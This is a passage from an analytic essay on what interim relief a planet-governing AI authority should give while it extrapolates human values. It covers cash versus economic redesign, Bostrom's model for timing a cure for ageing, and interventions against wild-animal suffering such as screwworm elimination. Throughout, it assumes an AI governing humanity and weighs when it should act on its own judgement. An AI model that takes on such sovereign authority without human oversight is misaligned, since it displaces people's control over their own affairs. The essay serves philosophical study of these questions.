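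Vinding doubts that people know so little about the long term, and the argument works only if they know nothing about it. If the AI had good reason to think that relief would make the verdict worse, the 95 per cent view would recommend waiting and would probably prevail. With poverty, the measured changes in values are small and would not clearly make the verdict better or worse, so the authority's position is close to the general's. It also shares the general's responsibility, since people would be starving under its command.

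### Cash or a new economy

An authority that decided to act could give poor people money or redesign the economies that keep them poor. Historical evidence strongly supports economic change. About 60 per cent of the world's people were extremely poor in 1950 and about 10 per cent in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon* (2026). Since 1990, most of the decline has come from growth in East and South Asia, and the World Bank now mainly recommends creating more and better jobs.

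But governments that tried to redesign whole economies have also caused some of the worst suffering on record. China's Great Leap Forward, which forced farmers into communes, led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people around 1960. After 1978, China let farming families sell what they grew beyond a quota, and hunger fell quickly. In the 1970s, Tanzania moved at least five million people into planned villages, often by force, and harvests fell. An AI authority might plan better, but it would still be deciding where people live, what work they do and who owns the land, which are among the questions the extrapolation is supposed to answer.

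Cash leaves more of these decisions to the people who receive it. *End of extreme poverty* (Kharas, Faye and colleagues, 2026) argues for replacing small pilot projects with a programme covering an entire country, at about $1 billion a year for five years. Faye runs GiveDirectly, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the paper acknowledges that cash does not build roads, staff clinics or train teachers. In Kenya, payments worth about 15 per cent of the local economy hardly raised prices, but nobody knows whether this would hold for a whole country. In the average country that Sahoo and colleagues studied, ending extreme poverty would take payments worth 11 per cent of national output each year, and so much foreign money could push up the exchange rate and hurt exporters.

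Some of these problems would be easy for an AI authority to solve. Where a war or a drought had emptied the markets, it could send food as well as money. It could start in one country and correct its mistakes before expanding, as long as this took weeks, not years. If the finished extrapolation supported a different policy, the AI could change or stop the payments, although people who relied on them would need time to adjust. Reversing a redesign of the economy would be harder, because millions of people would have to return to farms and trades that no longer existed.

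The form of the payments would affect how much power the authority gained by making them. A family that receives food money every month has reason to stay on good terms with the authority, while one that receives a large sum can buy a cow, a roof or goods to sell, and may soon need the authority less. Kharas and colleagues report that people invest more of a lump sum and spend more of a regular payment, but that continuing payments sustain the gains better. The authority could offer both and let each household choose, with a guaranteed minimum for those whose investments fail.

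## Ending ageing, and how long it is worth waiting for a verdict

Giving poor people food and money changes how they live but mostly doesn't change who is alive, whereas ending ageing would. An AI authority that could keep people young would prevent more deaths that way than through any other interim relief. It would also stop much of the generational turnover through which societies change their views. Waiting for the verdict would therefore do more harm than it would with hunger or cholera, but acting first could also affect the verdict more.

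### Forty years or fourteen hundred

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom tries to calculate how long a benefit such as ending ageing is worth delaying. The paper is about when to launch a superintelligence that might kill everyone, but much of the arithmetic also applies to an AI that is already running. Bostrom counts only people now alive and leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens, digital minds and the chance that the world is a simulation.

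The average person alive today can expect about 40 more years. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x must be below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

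That calculation compares launching now with never launching. In his next model, Bostrom lets the launch wait while researchers make it safer. People face a yearly death rate of m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r. Someone alive today can then expect this many more years if the launch comes at time t:

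E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by 1,400 years. The best launch date is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if that comes out below zero. In words, it is worth waiting until another year of safety work would save fewer lives than the year's ordinary deaths would cost.

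The table gives Bostrom's best delays for four levels of initial risk, when safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year.

| How the model values life | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years discounted by 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Discounted, and life after launch twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
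| The same, but each extra year of life adds less | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries but barely reduces the weight of the danger of dying soon. A better life after the launch shortens the wait because each year of delay is another year of the worse life. The longest delays come when safety improves fairly slowly. If it improves very fast, the safety work is soon finished, and if it hardly improves, waiting adds little safety while people continue to die.

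### A machine that is already running

For an AI authority, p₀ can stand for the chance that ending ageing today would spoil the verdict. The risk falls as the AI finishes reading people's values. If it starts at 5 per cent and halves every day, the formula gives a wait of nine days, during which about 1.5 million people die. If it halves every year, the best wait is nearly seven months, and about 35 million people die. If it falls by only 10 per cent a year, the AI should end ageing at once, because the extrapolation is progressing too slowly to justify the deaths.

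The model overstates how many people die during a short wait. It assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, or about 200 million people. The real number is a third of that, because most people alive are still far from old age. With the real rate, the nine-day wait becomes eleven days. The model also treats a spoiled verdict as equal to death. If a spoiled verdict only halved the value of people's lives, a 5 per cent risk of one would count as 2.5 per cent.

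Readers on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper complained that 1,400 years was arbitrary, and one suggested that a million or a billion years would favour immediate launch in nearly every case. Bostrom agreed that the number was somewhat arbitrary but pointed out that his fuller models would still often favour waiting. The simpler formula would too. With the risk falling by 10 per cent a year, the highest risk at which immediate action is best rises only from 18.6 to 19.2 per cent if people live for ever. The result depends mainly on the chance of missing the long life altogether, by dying first or through a failure.

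As long as the risk really falls, rerunning the model each year shortens the remaining wait, so it would not postpone launch forever, as another reader feared. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and the wait at 9.4 years, a year's progress reduces them to 45 per cent and 8.4 years. But Bostrom does describe two ways a delay could become endless. The people in charge could keep deciding that a slightly later launch would be better, as people do when they put off a cold swim. Or they could always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, with each group handing the decision to another like itself. He thinks both are more worrying when a single actor controls the timing, as an AI authority would. It could guard against endless delay by announcing in advance how much progress each further month of waiting has to bring.

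Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning reaching the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before using it widely. Similarly, an AI authority could develop a treatment for ageing while the extrapolation ran and decide later whether to release it. The laboratory work would change few people's values, though announcing a cure would probably change more.

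### Who counts, and who gets asked

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objected that Bostrom had counted only existing people and then ignored most of what they want. The calculation leaves out Häggström's own concern for future generations, for example. He expects that an ordinary person would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years. He also called it "shockingly elitist" to say nothing about consent, which he thinks should come from a solid majority of the world's population. He was not satisfied by Bostrom's disclaimer that the paper recommends no policy, because it lets Bostrom disown advice that readers will take from the paper anyway.

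Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, made much the same complaint in the forum discussion and added that people may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that he does not hold the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it could be one of several views represented in a "moral parliament". He said that a surgeon's patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the trade-offs. He conceded that people would probably quote the paper carelessly.

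Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom allows the probability of catastrophe to mean the expected share of humanity that dies. Under the simplest model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows only what raises life expectancy, not what is acceptable. People may reasonably object to such unequal outcomes, and may see a difference between killing a random group and allowing a risky technology to develop. This difference also matters to an AI authority, because particular old people will certainly die if it withholds a cure, while the harm from a spoiled verdict is uncertain and would fall on everyone.

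Caring even a little about later generations changes the results considerably. One reader supposed that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of their descendants. If the initial risk is 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the launch moves from eight months away to eleven years away. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent.

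An AI authority could ask people to consent to a delay, but their interests would differ greatly. Someone in their late eighties with a one in ten chance of dying each year has a 41 per cent chance of dying within five years, compared with about 0.35 per cent for a healthy 20-year-old. If each considered only their own survival, the older person would accept a far larger risk to the verdict. Bostrom notes that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours speed, since the old and sick have less to lose and can't wait for better odds.

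Bostrom suspects that people who say the old have already had a full life are confusing age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life to spend the rest in excellent health. People answering on the patients' behalf thought the patients would give up more. An AI authority that asked the young what the old want might also underestimate how much the old value their remaining time.

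### A delay of ten million years

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) had reached a nearly opposite conclusion by counting possible future people. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, could support 10²³ biological humans, so each second of delay in settling it loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any realistic delay lasts for years or decades. He calculated that reducing this risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

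Häggström finds the 2026 paper's focus on living people very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, but the older paper already considers what follows if only existing people count. If none of them will live to enjoy the settlement of space, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of their lives. That would be a disaster roughly on the scale of world poverty and disease, and preventing it would not automatically come first. If they have even a 1 per cent chance of living that long, they could gain enormously, but only if the technology arrives before they die. Bostrom concluded that someone with this view has to balance speed against safety, while someone who counts everyone equally, including those not yet born, should always choose safety.

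For an AI authority, the counterpart to extinction would be a permanently spoiled verdict. The comparison is imperfect because people might still live well under such a verdict.

### The break-even risk

Suppose the extrapolation needs five years. At 62 million deaths a year, 310 million people would die during the wait. Suppose also that ending ageing early might ruin the verdict for all 8.2 billion people now alive. The two expected losses are equal when the risk is 310 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 3.8 per cent. If the risk is higher, the AI should wait.

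This assumes that the AI could prevent every death from its first day, that waiting would remove the whole risk, and that a ruined verdict is as bad for a person as death. If a ruined verdict took away only a tenth of the value of people's lives, the break-even risk would be 38 per cent. The AI could also treat infections and injuries at once and delay only the cure for ageing. If two thirds of deaths come from ageing, about 207 million people would then die during the wait, and the break-even risk would be 2.5 per cent.

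Including future people makes the break-even risk much lower. Häggström recalls an earlier claim by Bostrom that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times a million lives. This implies 10¹⁶ future lives, about as many as a population of one billion would produce in a billion years if everybody lived to 100. With that many lives, the break-even risk is about 3 in 100 million. The calculation assumes that possible lives count as much as present ones, that humanity will last long enough to produce them, and that an early cure could ruin the verdict for all of them.

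No one could measure a risk that small, so on the impersonal view almost any doubt about the cure seems to justify a five-year wait. But waiting could also ruin the verdict. For example, angry relatives of the dying might sabotage the AI, or the deaths might change whose values it extrapolates. Only the difference between the two risks matters. If ending ageing had a 5 in 100 million chance of ruining the verdict and waiting had a 4 in 100 million chance, the extra risk would be only 1 in 100 million, and the AI should end ageing. Enormous stakes therefore justify waiting only if there is some reason, beyond a vague worry about acting, to think that acting is more dangerous than waiting.

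The AI also has to choose between 3.8 per cent and 3 in 100 million. The choice depends on whether future people count, which is one of the questions the verdict is supposed to answer. A forum reader suggested that CEV is close to a person-affecting view, since it consults only living people and takes account of everyone else through the wishes of the living. Those wishes may change on reflection. In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity with one that kills everyone. Only about a quarter thought extinction was uniquely bad, but about half did when asked to consider the long-term consequences. An AI could try to settle early whether future people count, using the kind of coarse extrapolation that Yudkowsky thought might be enough for first aid.

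### Keeping the choice open

Economists have studied a general reason to postpone irreversible decisions. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that if useful information is on its way, comparing average outcomes makes irreversible projects look better than they are. For example, a government that waits to learn what a wild valley is worth can still dam it later, but it can't restore the valley once it has built the dam. Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of waiting quasi-option value.

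Suppose, with invented numbers, that ending ageing now would save lives during the wait, a benefit of 1. In the long run, ending ageing has an 80 per cent chance of being good, with a value of 10, and a 20 per cent chance of doing lasting damage, with a value of −30. Acting now is therefore worth 1 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 3. If the AI waits but learns nothing, acting later is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so it seems better to act now. But if the AI will learn which case is true, it can act only in the good one, and waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The quasi-option value is then 8 − 2 = 6, which outweighs the benefit of 1 from acting early.

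Waiting has an advantage only if some effects of ending ageing can't be undone. If the AI could end ageing now and undo all the effects after discovering a problem, acting at once would be worth 1 + 8 = 9. In reality, it could stop the treatment, but it could not undo the years people had spent expecting to live for centuries. Stopping would also condemn people to age after they had arranged their lives around the treatment.

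Delaying a cure for ageing lets people die, which need not be true of delaying a dam. The early benefit, which the example set at 1, should include the lives saved by not waiting. If that benefit were more than 6, the AI should act now despite what it might learn by waiting. Quasi-option value therefore supports delay only if the information gained is worth more than the lives at stake during the wait.

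Bostrom includes something similar in a model of safety tests. The risk could be any of seven levels from 1 to 99 per cent, all equally likely at first, and each test fails with a probability equal to the current risk. Leaving aside safety work between tests, one pass would lower the average estimate from 50 to about 20 per cent, and one failure would raise it to about 80. The best plan is then a rule for responding to results rather than a fixed date. An AI authority could give the treatment to a few thousand volunteers and check whether their values changed in ways it had not predicted. A short trial could reveal an early mistake, though it would not show how people change after three centuries.

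### When generations stop replacing each other

Opinion in a society can change because people change their minds or because people with different opinions replace them. If most change comes from replacement, ending death would slow it. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared these explanations using American surveys in which the same people were interviewed three times over four years. If people update their views for good, their third answer should resemble the second more than the first. If they have settled views and waver around them, both earlier answers should predict the third about equally well. Across 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour, the results were complex but fitted settled views somewhat better.

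Later work on more than 500 questions from the same survey found stronger evidence that most answers reflect views people formed before adulthood. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* reports that researchers generally agree that adults rarely make lasting changes to most such views, though they sometimes shift substantially. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes that the earlier studies followed people for only a few years. It uses six long-running surveys and allows for both early influences and continued change, because other research had found that people's values shift after major life events.

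For a five-year wait, the short surveys are the better guide, and they suggest that most adults would keep their values whether or not the AI cured them of ageing. Over centuries, the long surveys matter more. Someone who lives for 1,400 years would go through many more marriages, careers and bereavements than anyone in these studies. Nobody knows whether adults have settled views because they formed them early or because their brains have aged. If brain ageing is the cause, a treatment that made people biologically young might make them open to persuasion again.

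Ending death could slow change in a live base, by an amount that depends on the number of births. Suppose half of the world's 8.2 billion people accept some moral claim, 80 per cent of each new generation will accept it as adults, and nobody changes their mind. With ordinary deaths, acceptance reaches nearly 80 per cent within about a century. If nobody dies and births continue at 132 million a year, it reaches 68.5 per cent after a century. If people also stop having children to avoid overcrowding, it stays at 50 per cent for ever.

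Slower change could be good or bad. An ageless population would take longer to correct a real injustice that the younger generation had noticed, but its older members would also protect the verdict from a fashion the young had fallen for. An ideal extrapolation would not need older generations to die, but a process in which people do the reflecting themselves might. Ending ageing is therefore a greater danger to MacAskill's long reflection than to a CEV that finishes in a week.

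Death also removes people from power. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found in 2019 that when a leading life scientist died early, researchers who had not worked with that scientist published roughly 8 per cent more in the field. Professors and presidents who did not age might keep newcomers out for centuries. Term limits could deal with much of this, and they are a better way to make room for newcomers than letting billions of people die.

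### The people who die during the wait

Waiting also changes a live base, because the 310 million people who would die over five years would drop out of it. Most of them would be old. Suppose 50 per cent of all people accept the moral claim, but only 20 per cent of those who die do. Their deaths alone would raise acceptance among the survivors to 51.2 per cent. This small shift would matter only if the verdict were close, but ending ageing would prevent it. An AI that delayed the cure to keep its input from changing would still let these deaths change it.

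It would also be unfair to the people who died. A woman of 88 has the same claim to a say on the first day as anyone else, but she would lose her say if she died during the AI's delay. A recorded base would still include her, but the people in it made their plans and promises expecting to live seventy or eighty years. A man who wants to marry for life may not want to stay married for fourteen centuries. The AI would have to work out what the recorded people would want if they knew how long they would live, which is a large part of the extrapolation.

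### Treatment on request and preserved brains

An AI authority could offer treatment for ageing only to those who ask for it. This respects people who don't want a longer life, but it may not limit the effect on values much, because many people would probably accept. A more cautious offer would keep frail people alive during the wait without making them young or promising them centuries. Most of them would then live until the verdict. A man of 90 with a failing heart would get a few more years with his family, much as he would from a good hospital, and his grandchildren would have little reason to rethink their own lives.

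Slowing ageing would make a longer extrapolation easier to justify. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent. People could then wait 50 years for safer AI with the same risk of dying that they now face in fewer than 10. The same treatment would give an AI authority more time to reach its verdict, so slowing ageing need not conflict with protecting the extrapolation.

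If the AI judged even that too risky, it could preserve the brains of people who die and try to revive them later. Several forum readers criticised the 2026 paper for leaving this out. Bostrom replied that current methods might already be good enough, and may have been for decades, but that hardly anybody uses them. In 2018 a method that combines chemical fixation with deep cold won a prize for preserving the fine structure of a pig's brain. Nobody has revived a person or any other mammal from such a state, and people disagree about whether a copy made from a preserved brain would be the same person.

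Even an uncertain method of preservation would reduce the expected loss of life from waiting. If it gave each person who died a 30 per cent chance of revival, the expected loss over five years would fall from 310 million to 217 million lives, and the break-even risk would fall from 3.8 to about 2.6 per cent. The AI would have to reach about 170,000 people a day, many of them far from a hospital, and get their permission beforehand. Many families would refuse because their religion requires prompt burial or cremation. For those who agreed, the AI might also be able to read their values from the preserved brain, so that people who died during the wait could still influence the verdict.

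## Wild-animal suffering

CEV extrapolates only humans, so wild animals have no influence on its result, whereas a person who dies while the extrapolation is running might still influence it through a record of their values or a preserved brain. Wild animals fall ill and starve as people do, and an AI authority might be the first power able to help them on a large scale. But people disagree more about helping wild animals than about feeding hungry people, and they know much less about the effects.

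### How many wild animals there are

Brian Tomasik, who writes about suffering in nature, offers what he calls amateur estimates of wild-animal numbers in Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there*. The table compares some of his estimates with the human population.

| Group | Number alive at one time | Number per person |
|---|---|---|
| Land livestock | 24 billion | 3 |
| Wild birds | 100 to 400 billion | 12 to 49 |
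| Wild mammals | 100 billion to 1 trillion | 12 to 120 |
| Reptiles | 100 billion to 100 trillion | 12 to 12,000 |
| Amphibians | 100 billion to 100 trillion | 12 to 12,000 |
| Fish | 10 trillion to 1 quadrillion or more | 1,200 to 120,000 |
| Land arthropods, such as insects and mites | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ | 12 million to 1.2 billion |
| Nematode worms | 10²⁰ to 10²² | 12 billion to 1.2 trillion |

Researchers disagree even about the total weight of wild mammals, which are easier to count than most animals. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, rejected a rival method because it put the combined weight of just 158 species at 55 million tonnes. They had earlier estimated about 20 million tonnes for all wild land mammals. A 2022 study estimated that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, but Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and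 abundance*, noted that such totals are still uncertain.

*The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) gives the best estimate of the number of small land animals. It combines measurements from about 500 sites and estimates that 10¹⁹ arthropods live in soil, give or take a factor of two. About 95 per cent are mites and springtails, tiny wingless relatives of insects. Estimates for arthropods above ground are more uncertain.

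Whether these totals matter depends on which animals can feel anything. *Three preconditions for helping wild animals at scale* cites recent reviews that found many groups of fish and invertebrates more likely to be sentient than people commonly assume, although the evidence is still sparse. There are perhaps a hundred wild sentient animals for each person if only mammals and birds are sentient, and about a billion if mites are too.

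### Whether most of these lives are bad

The argument that most wild animals have bad lives begins with how animals breed. A female dust mite, in Tomasik's example, lives for at most 70 days and lays 60 to 100 eggs. If the population stays the same size, on average only two of her offspring live long enough to breed. The philosopher Oscar Horta argued in 2010 that because so many species reproduce this way, most animals probably die soon after they come into existence, often painfully and with little enjoyment to make up for it. The charity Animal Ethics thinks people overlook this because they picture large mammals when they imagine wild animals.

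In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng tried to derive a similar conclusion from evolutionary theory. Enjoyment and suffering motivate animals, but both presumably use energy, so natural selection should produce them without waste. Ng concluded that nature probably contains more suffering than enjoyment. In 2019 Ng and Zach Groff found an error in the model. The corrected model did not show which was greater, and they recommended a somewhat less pessimistic view of nature.

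In a simplified model, total suffering can be greater or less than total enjoyment, depending on how steeply the resources a feeling uses rise with its intensity. Nobody has measured this relationship. Suppose 2 offspring in 80 succeed, and natural selection makes success feel as different from failure as it can for a given average use of resources. Failure is then 39 times as common as success, so it takes fewer resources to give the few successes intense enjoyment and the many failures mild suffering. If resource use rises with the square of intensity, total enjoyment equals total suffering. If it rises with the cube, there is about six times as much suffering as enjoyment. If it rises with the power of 1.5, there is 39 times as much enjoyment as suffering.

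Horta's argument doesn't depend on Ng's model, but it has its own difficulties. Many eggs and larvae die before they have a nervous system capable of pain, and others die quickly. Suppose a frog has 2,000 offspring, and the 1,998 that die young each suffer for ten minutes. Their suffering adds up to about two weeks, while the two survivors may live for years. Whether those years outweigh the two weeks depends on how intense the pain was and how good the years were. Heather Browning and Walter Veit argue that pessimists overlook the everyday pleasures of animals that survive. An AI authority therefore couldn't assume that most wild lives are bad, but it wouldn't need that assumption to act against a particular cause of severe pain.

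### The New World screwworm

The clearest candidate is the New World screwworm, a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds and on the moist membranes of warm-blooded animals. The larvae burrow in and eat the living flesh. The Hastings Center's *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species* explains that the growing wound attracts more flies and bacteria, and that the animal usually dies of sepsis. An infestation can reportedly kill a healthy steer within weeks. Reports from human patients suggest the death is slow and painful.

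American entomologists found a way to remove the screwworm fly without poisoning anything else. Workers rear the flies in factories, sterilise the pupae with radiation and release the adults from aircraft. A wild female usually mates only once, so if she mates with a sterile male she leaves no offspring.

The method works better as the wild population shrinks. Suppose there are a million wild males and a million wild females, and each fertile mating produces five daughters and five sons. If aircraft release 9 million sterile males each generation, only one mating in ten is fertile at first, and the number of wild females falls to 500,000. Wild males are then a smaller share of all males, so the number of females falls to about 132,000 in the next generation, then 9,500, then 50, then zero. Real campaigns are slower because flies migrate and released males compete less well for mates.

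The United States eliminated the screwworm by 1966, then worked with its neighbours to push the fly south through Mexico and Central America. The fly survived across most of South America, but further releases in Panama kept it from returning north until the barrier failed in 2023. By October 2026, Mexico and Central America had reported more than 209,400 cases in animals and 2,850 in people (Gibbs, 2026, *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*). *Flesh-eating screwworm has reached the US* (Saltman, 2026) attributes the comeback to organised crime.

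On 3 June 2026 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) confirmed the country's first case of the outbreak, in the navel of a three-week-old calf in Texas. Burton (2026), in *Screwworm outbreak expands in US with new cases found in New Mexico*, put the American total at 56 by 20 October, and Gibbs reported 116 on 6 November. Scott (2026), in *More New World screwworm cases are detected*, reported on 2 December that cases had kept rising in November and that Texas, New Mexico and Arizona had restrictions on moving livestock. These totals surely miss most infested deer and other wildlife, since nobody examines wild animals as closely as ranchers examine calves.

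### Removing a species on purpose

In May 2025, a group of ethicists, biologists and social scientists asked in *Science* whether people should drive the screwworm to extinction. Their paper, *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues, 2025), described three ways to improve on ordinary sterile flies, all using a strain whose female larvae mature only if they receive the antibiotic tetracycline.

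A factory can withhold the drug so that only males emerge. This saves money, and because males need less radiation than females, they stay healthier and mate more successfully. They also can't waste time mating with sterile females released alongside them. Workers can also release the males without sterilising them. Their daughters then die and their sons pass the trait on, but the trait fades after a few generations. By June 2026, USDA was promoting an engineered male-only fly (Eastman 2026, *Screwworm Cases Rise in US as Officials Deploy Sterile Flies and AI*).

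The third method adds a gene drive, which passes a trait to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of the usual half. If a drive worked perfectly and did its carriers no harm, it could spread from 1 per cent of the gene copies in a population to more than 99 per cent in nine generations, or about six months for screwworms in warm weather. A drive that kills females would spread more slowly. It would also be harder to reverse, since each generation spreads it further without new releases.

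Most of the group found the case for eliminating the screwworm compelling. The fly causes great suffering, treatment is difficult, and removing it from North and Central America had no known substantial effect on the environment. The case against elimination rests mainly on whatever value a species has in itself. Kaebnick and colleagues suspected that dislike of parasites might also influence people's judgement. Conservationists have been willing to exterminate lice that live only on endangered birds, though many of them say that all species have equal intrinsic value.

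Although malaria kills far more people than the screwworm does, the group did not endorse eliminating the mosquitoes that carry it, because doctors and engineers can attack the malaria parasite directly and leave the mosquitoes alive. The group also rejected any plan to clear rats from islands that carried more than a negligible risk of wiping out rats everywhere. Its standard therefore requires that the harm be severe and that there be no other way to stop it.

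Yet four members wrote in the Hastings Center essay that the group reached its conclusion mainly because of the suffering of domestic animals, not wild ones, since people probably have weaker duties to animals that aren't in their care. An AI authority might not be able to rely on that distinction, because once it governed the whole planet and could treat an infested deer as easily as a cow, it would be hard to say that the deer was outside its care.

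Ending the screwworm would not permanently reduce the number of fawns that die young. In a stable population, all but two of a doe's offspring, on average, die before breeding, whatever kills them. If larvae kill fewer of them, the herd grows until hunger, wolves or another disease kills more. That may still be an improvement, since a wolf usually kills faster than larvae do. But a lasting reduction in early deaths would require reducing births.

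### Vaccines, contraceptives and Pearce's plan

Some measures do not alter animals' genes. Since the late 1970s, European governments have eliminated rabies from foxes across most of western Europe by scattering bait that contains a vaccine. On Assateague Island, off the American east coast, rangers shot wild mares with darts carrying a contraceptive vaccine. The mares had fewer foals and lived longer, because repeated pregnancy and nursing had been wearing them out. The contraceptive wears off within a year or two without boosters, so rangers can stop the programme if they regret it. Contraception might allow an AI authority to cure disease in a herd without the herd outgrowing its food supply, but darting animals as numerous as mice would take an extraordinary number of machines.

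The philosopher David Pearce (2026) goes much further in *Avoiding Ethical Catastrophes*. He proposes that AI monitor every cubic metre of the living world and regulate animals' fertility with contraceptive vaccines and adjustable gene drives. Predators would at first live apart from their prey and eat meat grown from cells. Engineers would later rewrite the predators' genomes so that they could live on plants. Other genetic changes would replace pain with differing degrees of pleasure, which would still guide what an animal seeks and avoids. Pearce would begin with pilot studies and expects immense opposition from ecologists, bioethicists and much of the public.

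Pearce also warns that a machine ordered to abolish suffering might end all life because that is the easiest way to do it, so he wants law and code to protect the life of every sentient being. That would prevent the worst case, but his plan would still change almost every wild species. It could be the extrapolation's result, but as a proposal for the final form of nature, it is a poor choice for interim relief. The vaccines and contraceptives could start before the extrapolation finishes, as long as people could later stop them.

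### Whether animals belong in the extrapolation base

According to Arbital, Yudkowsky gives three reasons for leaving other mammals out of CEV's base. First, the builders might be wrong that mammals matter morally, and including them would make the mistake permanent. If people would care about mammals after enough thought, their extrapolated wishes will protect mammals anyway. Second, an extrapolated animal might want something terrible, such as to become a god-emperor ruling over other suffering animals. Third, some people may not care about animals at all, and Yudkowsky thinks it fair that those who do should have to use some of their own influence to protect them.

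Arbital concedes that the first two reasons, taken alone, would equally justify the builders in extrapolating only themselves. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third, which is partly about power. Animals don't fund the project and can't withdraw their support from it. Newborns can't either, but Yudkowsky includes them, partly because their relatives might take offence, and animals have no relatives who could object to the programmers.

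In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret proposes that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) should extrapolate the volitions of all sentient beings, not just humans. Moret compares human-only CEV with a version that extrapolates only men. Men might decide on reflection to treat women fairly, but nobody should have to depend on that. The risk is greater for animals, because humans already make them suffer in factory farms for very little benefit. Moret also fears that a civilisation guided only by human wishes could spread wildlife, and its suffering, to other planets.

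Moret answers Yudkowsky's first reason by arguing that doubt about whether a being matters is a reason to treat it cautiously and does not justify leaving it out. Some animals might have strange or violent wishes, such as a lion's wish to hunt, but Moret argues that its far more numerous victims' wish to avoid agony would count too. To stop the AI from filling the base with easily pleased minds, Moret would have it serve the beings that exist at each moment and add new ones only after they come into existence. The AI could not then justify creating a trillion such minds by pointing to their satisfaction.

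Moret's case against complete exclusion seems strong, but the proposal is hard to apply to very numerous animals. Soil mites and springtails outnumber humans by a billion to one, so they would decide the future of the planet if each counted as much as a person. Giving them less weight requires a scale for comparing minds, and somebody would have to choose it before the extrapolation began, which brings back the kind of built-in moral judgement that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid. The extrapolation base would also change quickly. Dust mites live for at most 70 days, so their population would turn over at least five times a year.

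Moret has doubts as well. An attempt that almost succeeded could be worse than a more modest one, for example if the AI created vast numbers of digital minds but failed to notice that they were suffering. A backlash from people who favour ordinary CEV might also leave animals worse off. Moret leaves open whether anybody should try the idea in practice.

Yudkowsky's design might protect animals even without including them in the extrapolation. Arbital argues that few people would gain much from hurting animals after superintelligence arrives, so a small minority who strongly object should be able to prevent it. This is plausible for factory farms, but less so for wolves killing deer. People who love wilderness may object just as strongly to changing it, and Yudkowsky's rules give objections more weight than requests, so these people could prevent anyone from rescuing the deer.

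### What people say about intervening

Surveys suggest that people judge these measures by their purpose and by how controllable they are. In 2018 the Pew Research Center found that 70 per cent of Americans thought it appropriate to engineer mosquitoes to reproduce less and spread less disease, but only 32 per cent thought it appropriate to bring back an extinct animal. Jones and colleagues asked 1,018 American adults in 2019 about gene drives against farm pests. Support was 22 percentage points higher if scientists could limit a drive's spread, and 12 points higher if the target species was non-native.

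Neither survey included a question about relieving wild animals' pain for the animals' own sake, and both covered only one country. Kaebnick and colleagues note that sterile flies have historically met little or no public resistance, although the radiation used to sterilize them also alters genes. But sterile flies save ranchers money, so this tolerance is weak evidence of how people would respond to a plan to help deer.

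Kaebnick and colleagues think that local people, and Indigenous peoples in particular, should usually have the main say over the release of modified organisms. Decisions about complete extinction are harder, because people who live far from a species may also have a stake in whether it exists. An AI authority could consult all of them, and most would probably agree easily about screwworms. Their answers about wolves would vary much more and might change on reflection.

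### Acting before people agree

One argument for the AI to act is the scale of the harm. If soil arthropods live for a year on average, about 27 quadrillion die every day. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that they can feel anything, and that each death would then matter one millionth as much as a human death. The expected loss would still equal 27,000 human deaths a day. But if both numbers were one in a billion, it would equal about one human death every five weeks. The total depends almost entirely on these two guesses, so an AI that acted on the larger figure would be putting the world's soils at risk on the basis of a guess. The calculation also counts each death as a loss, which is wrong if death ends a life of pain.

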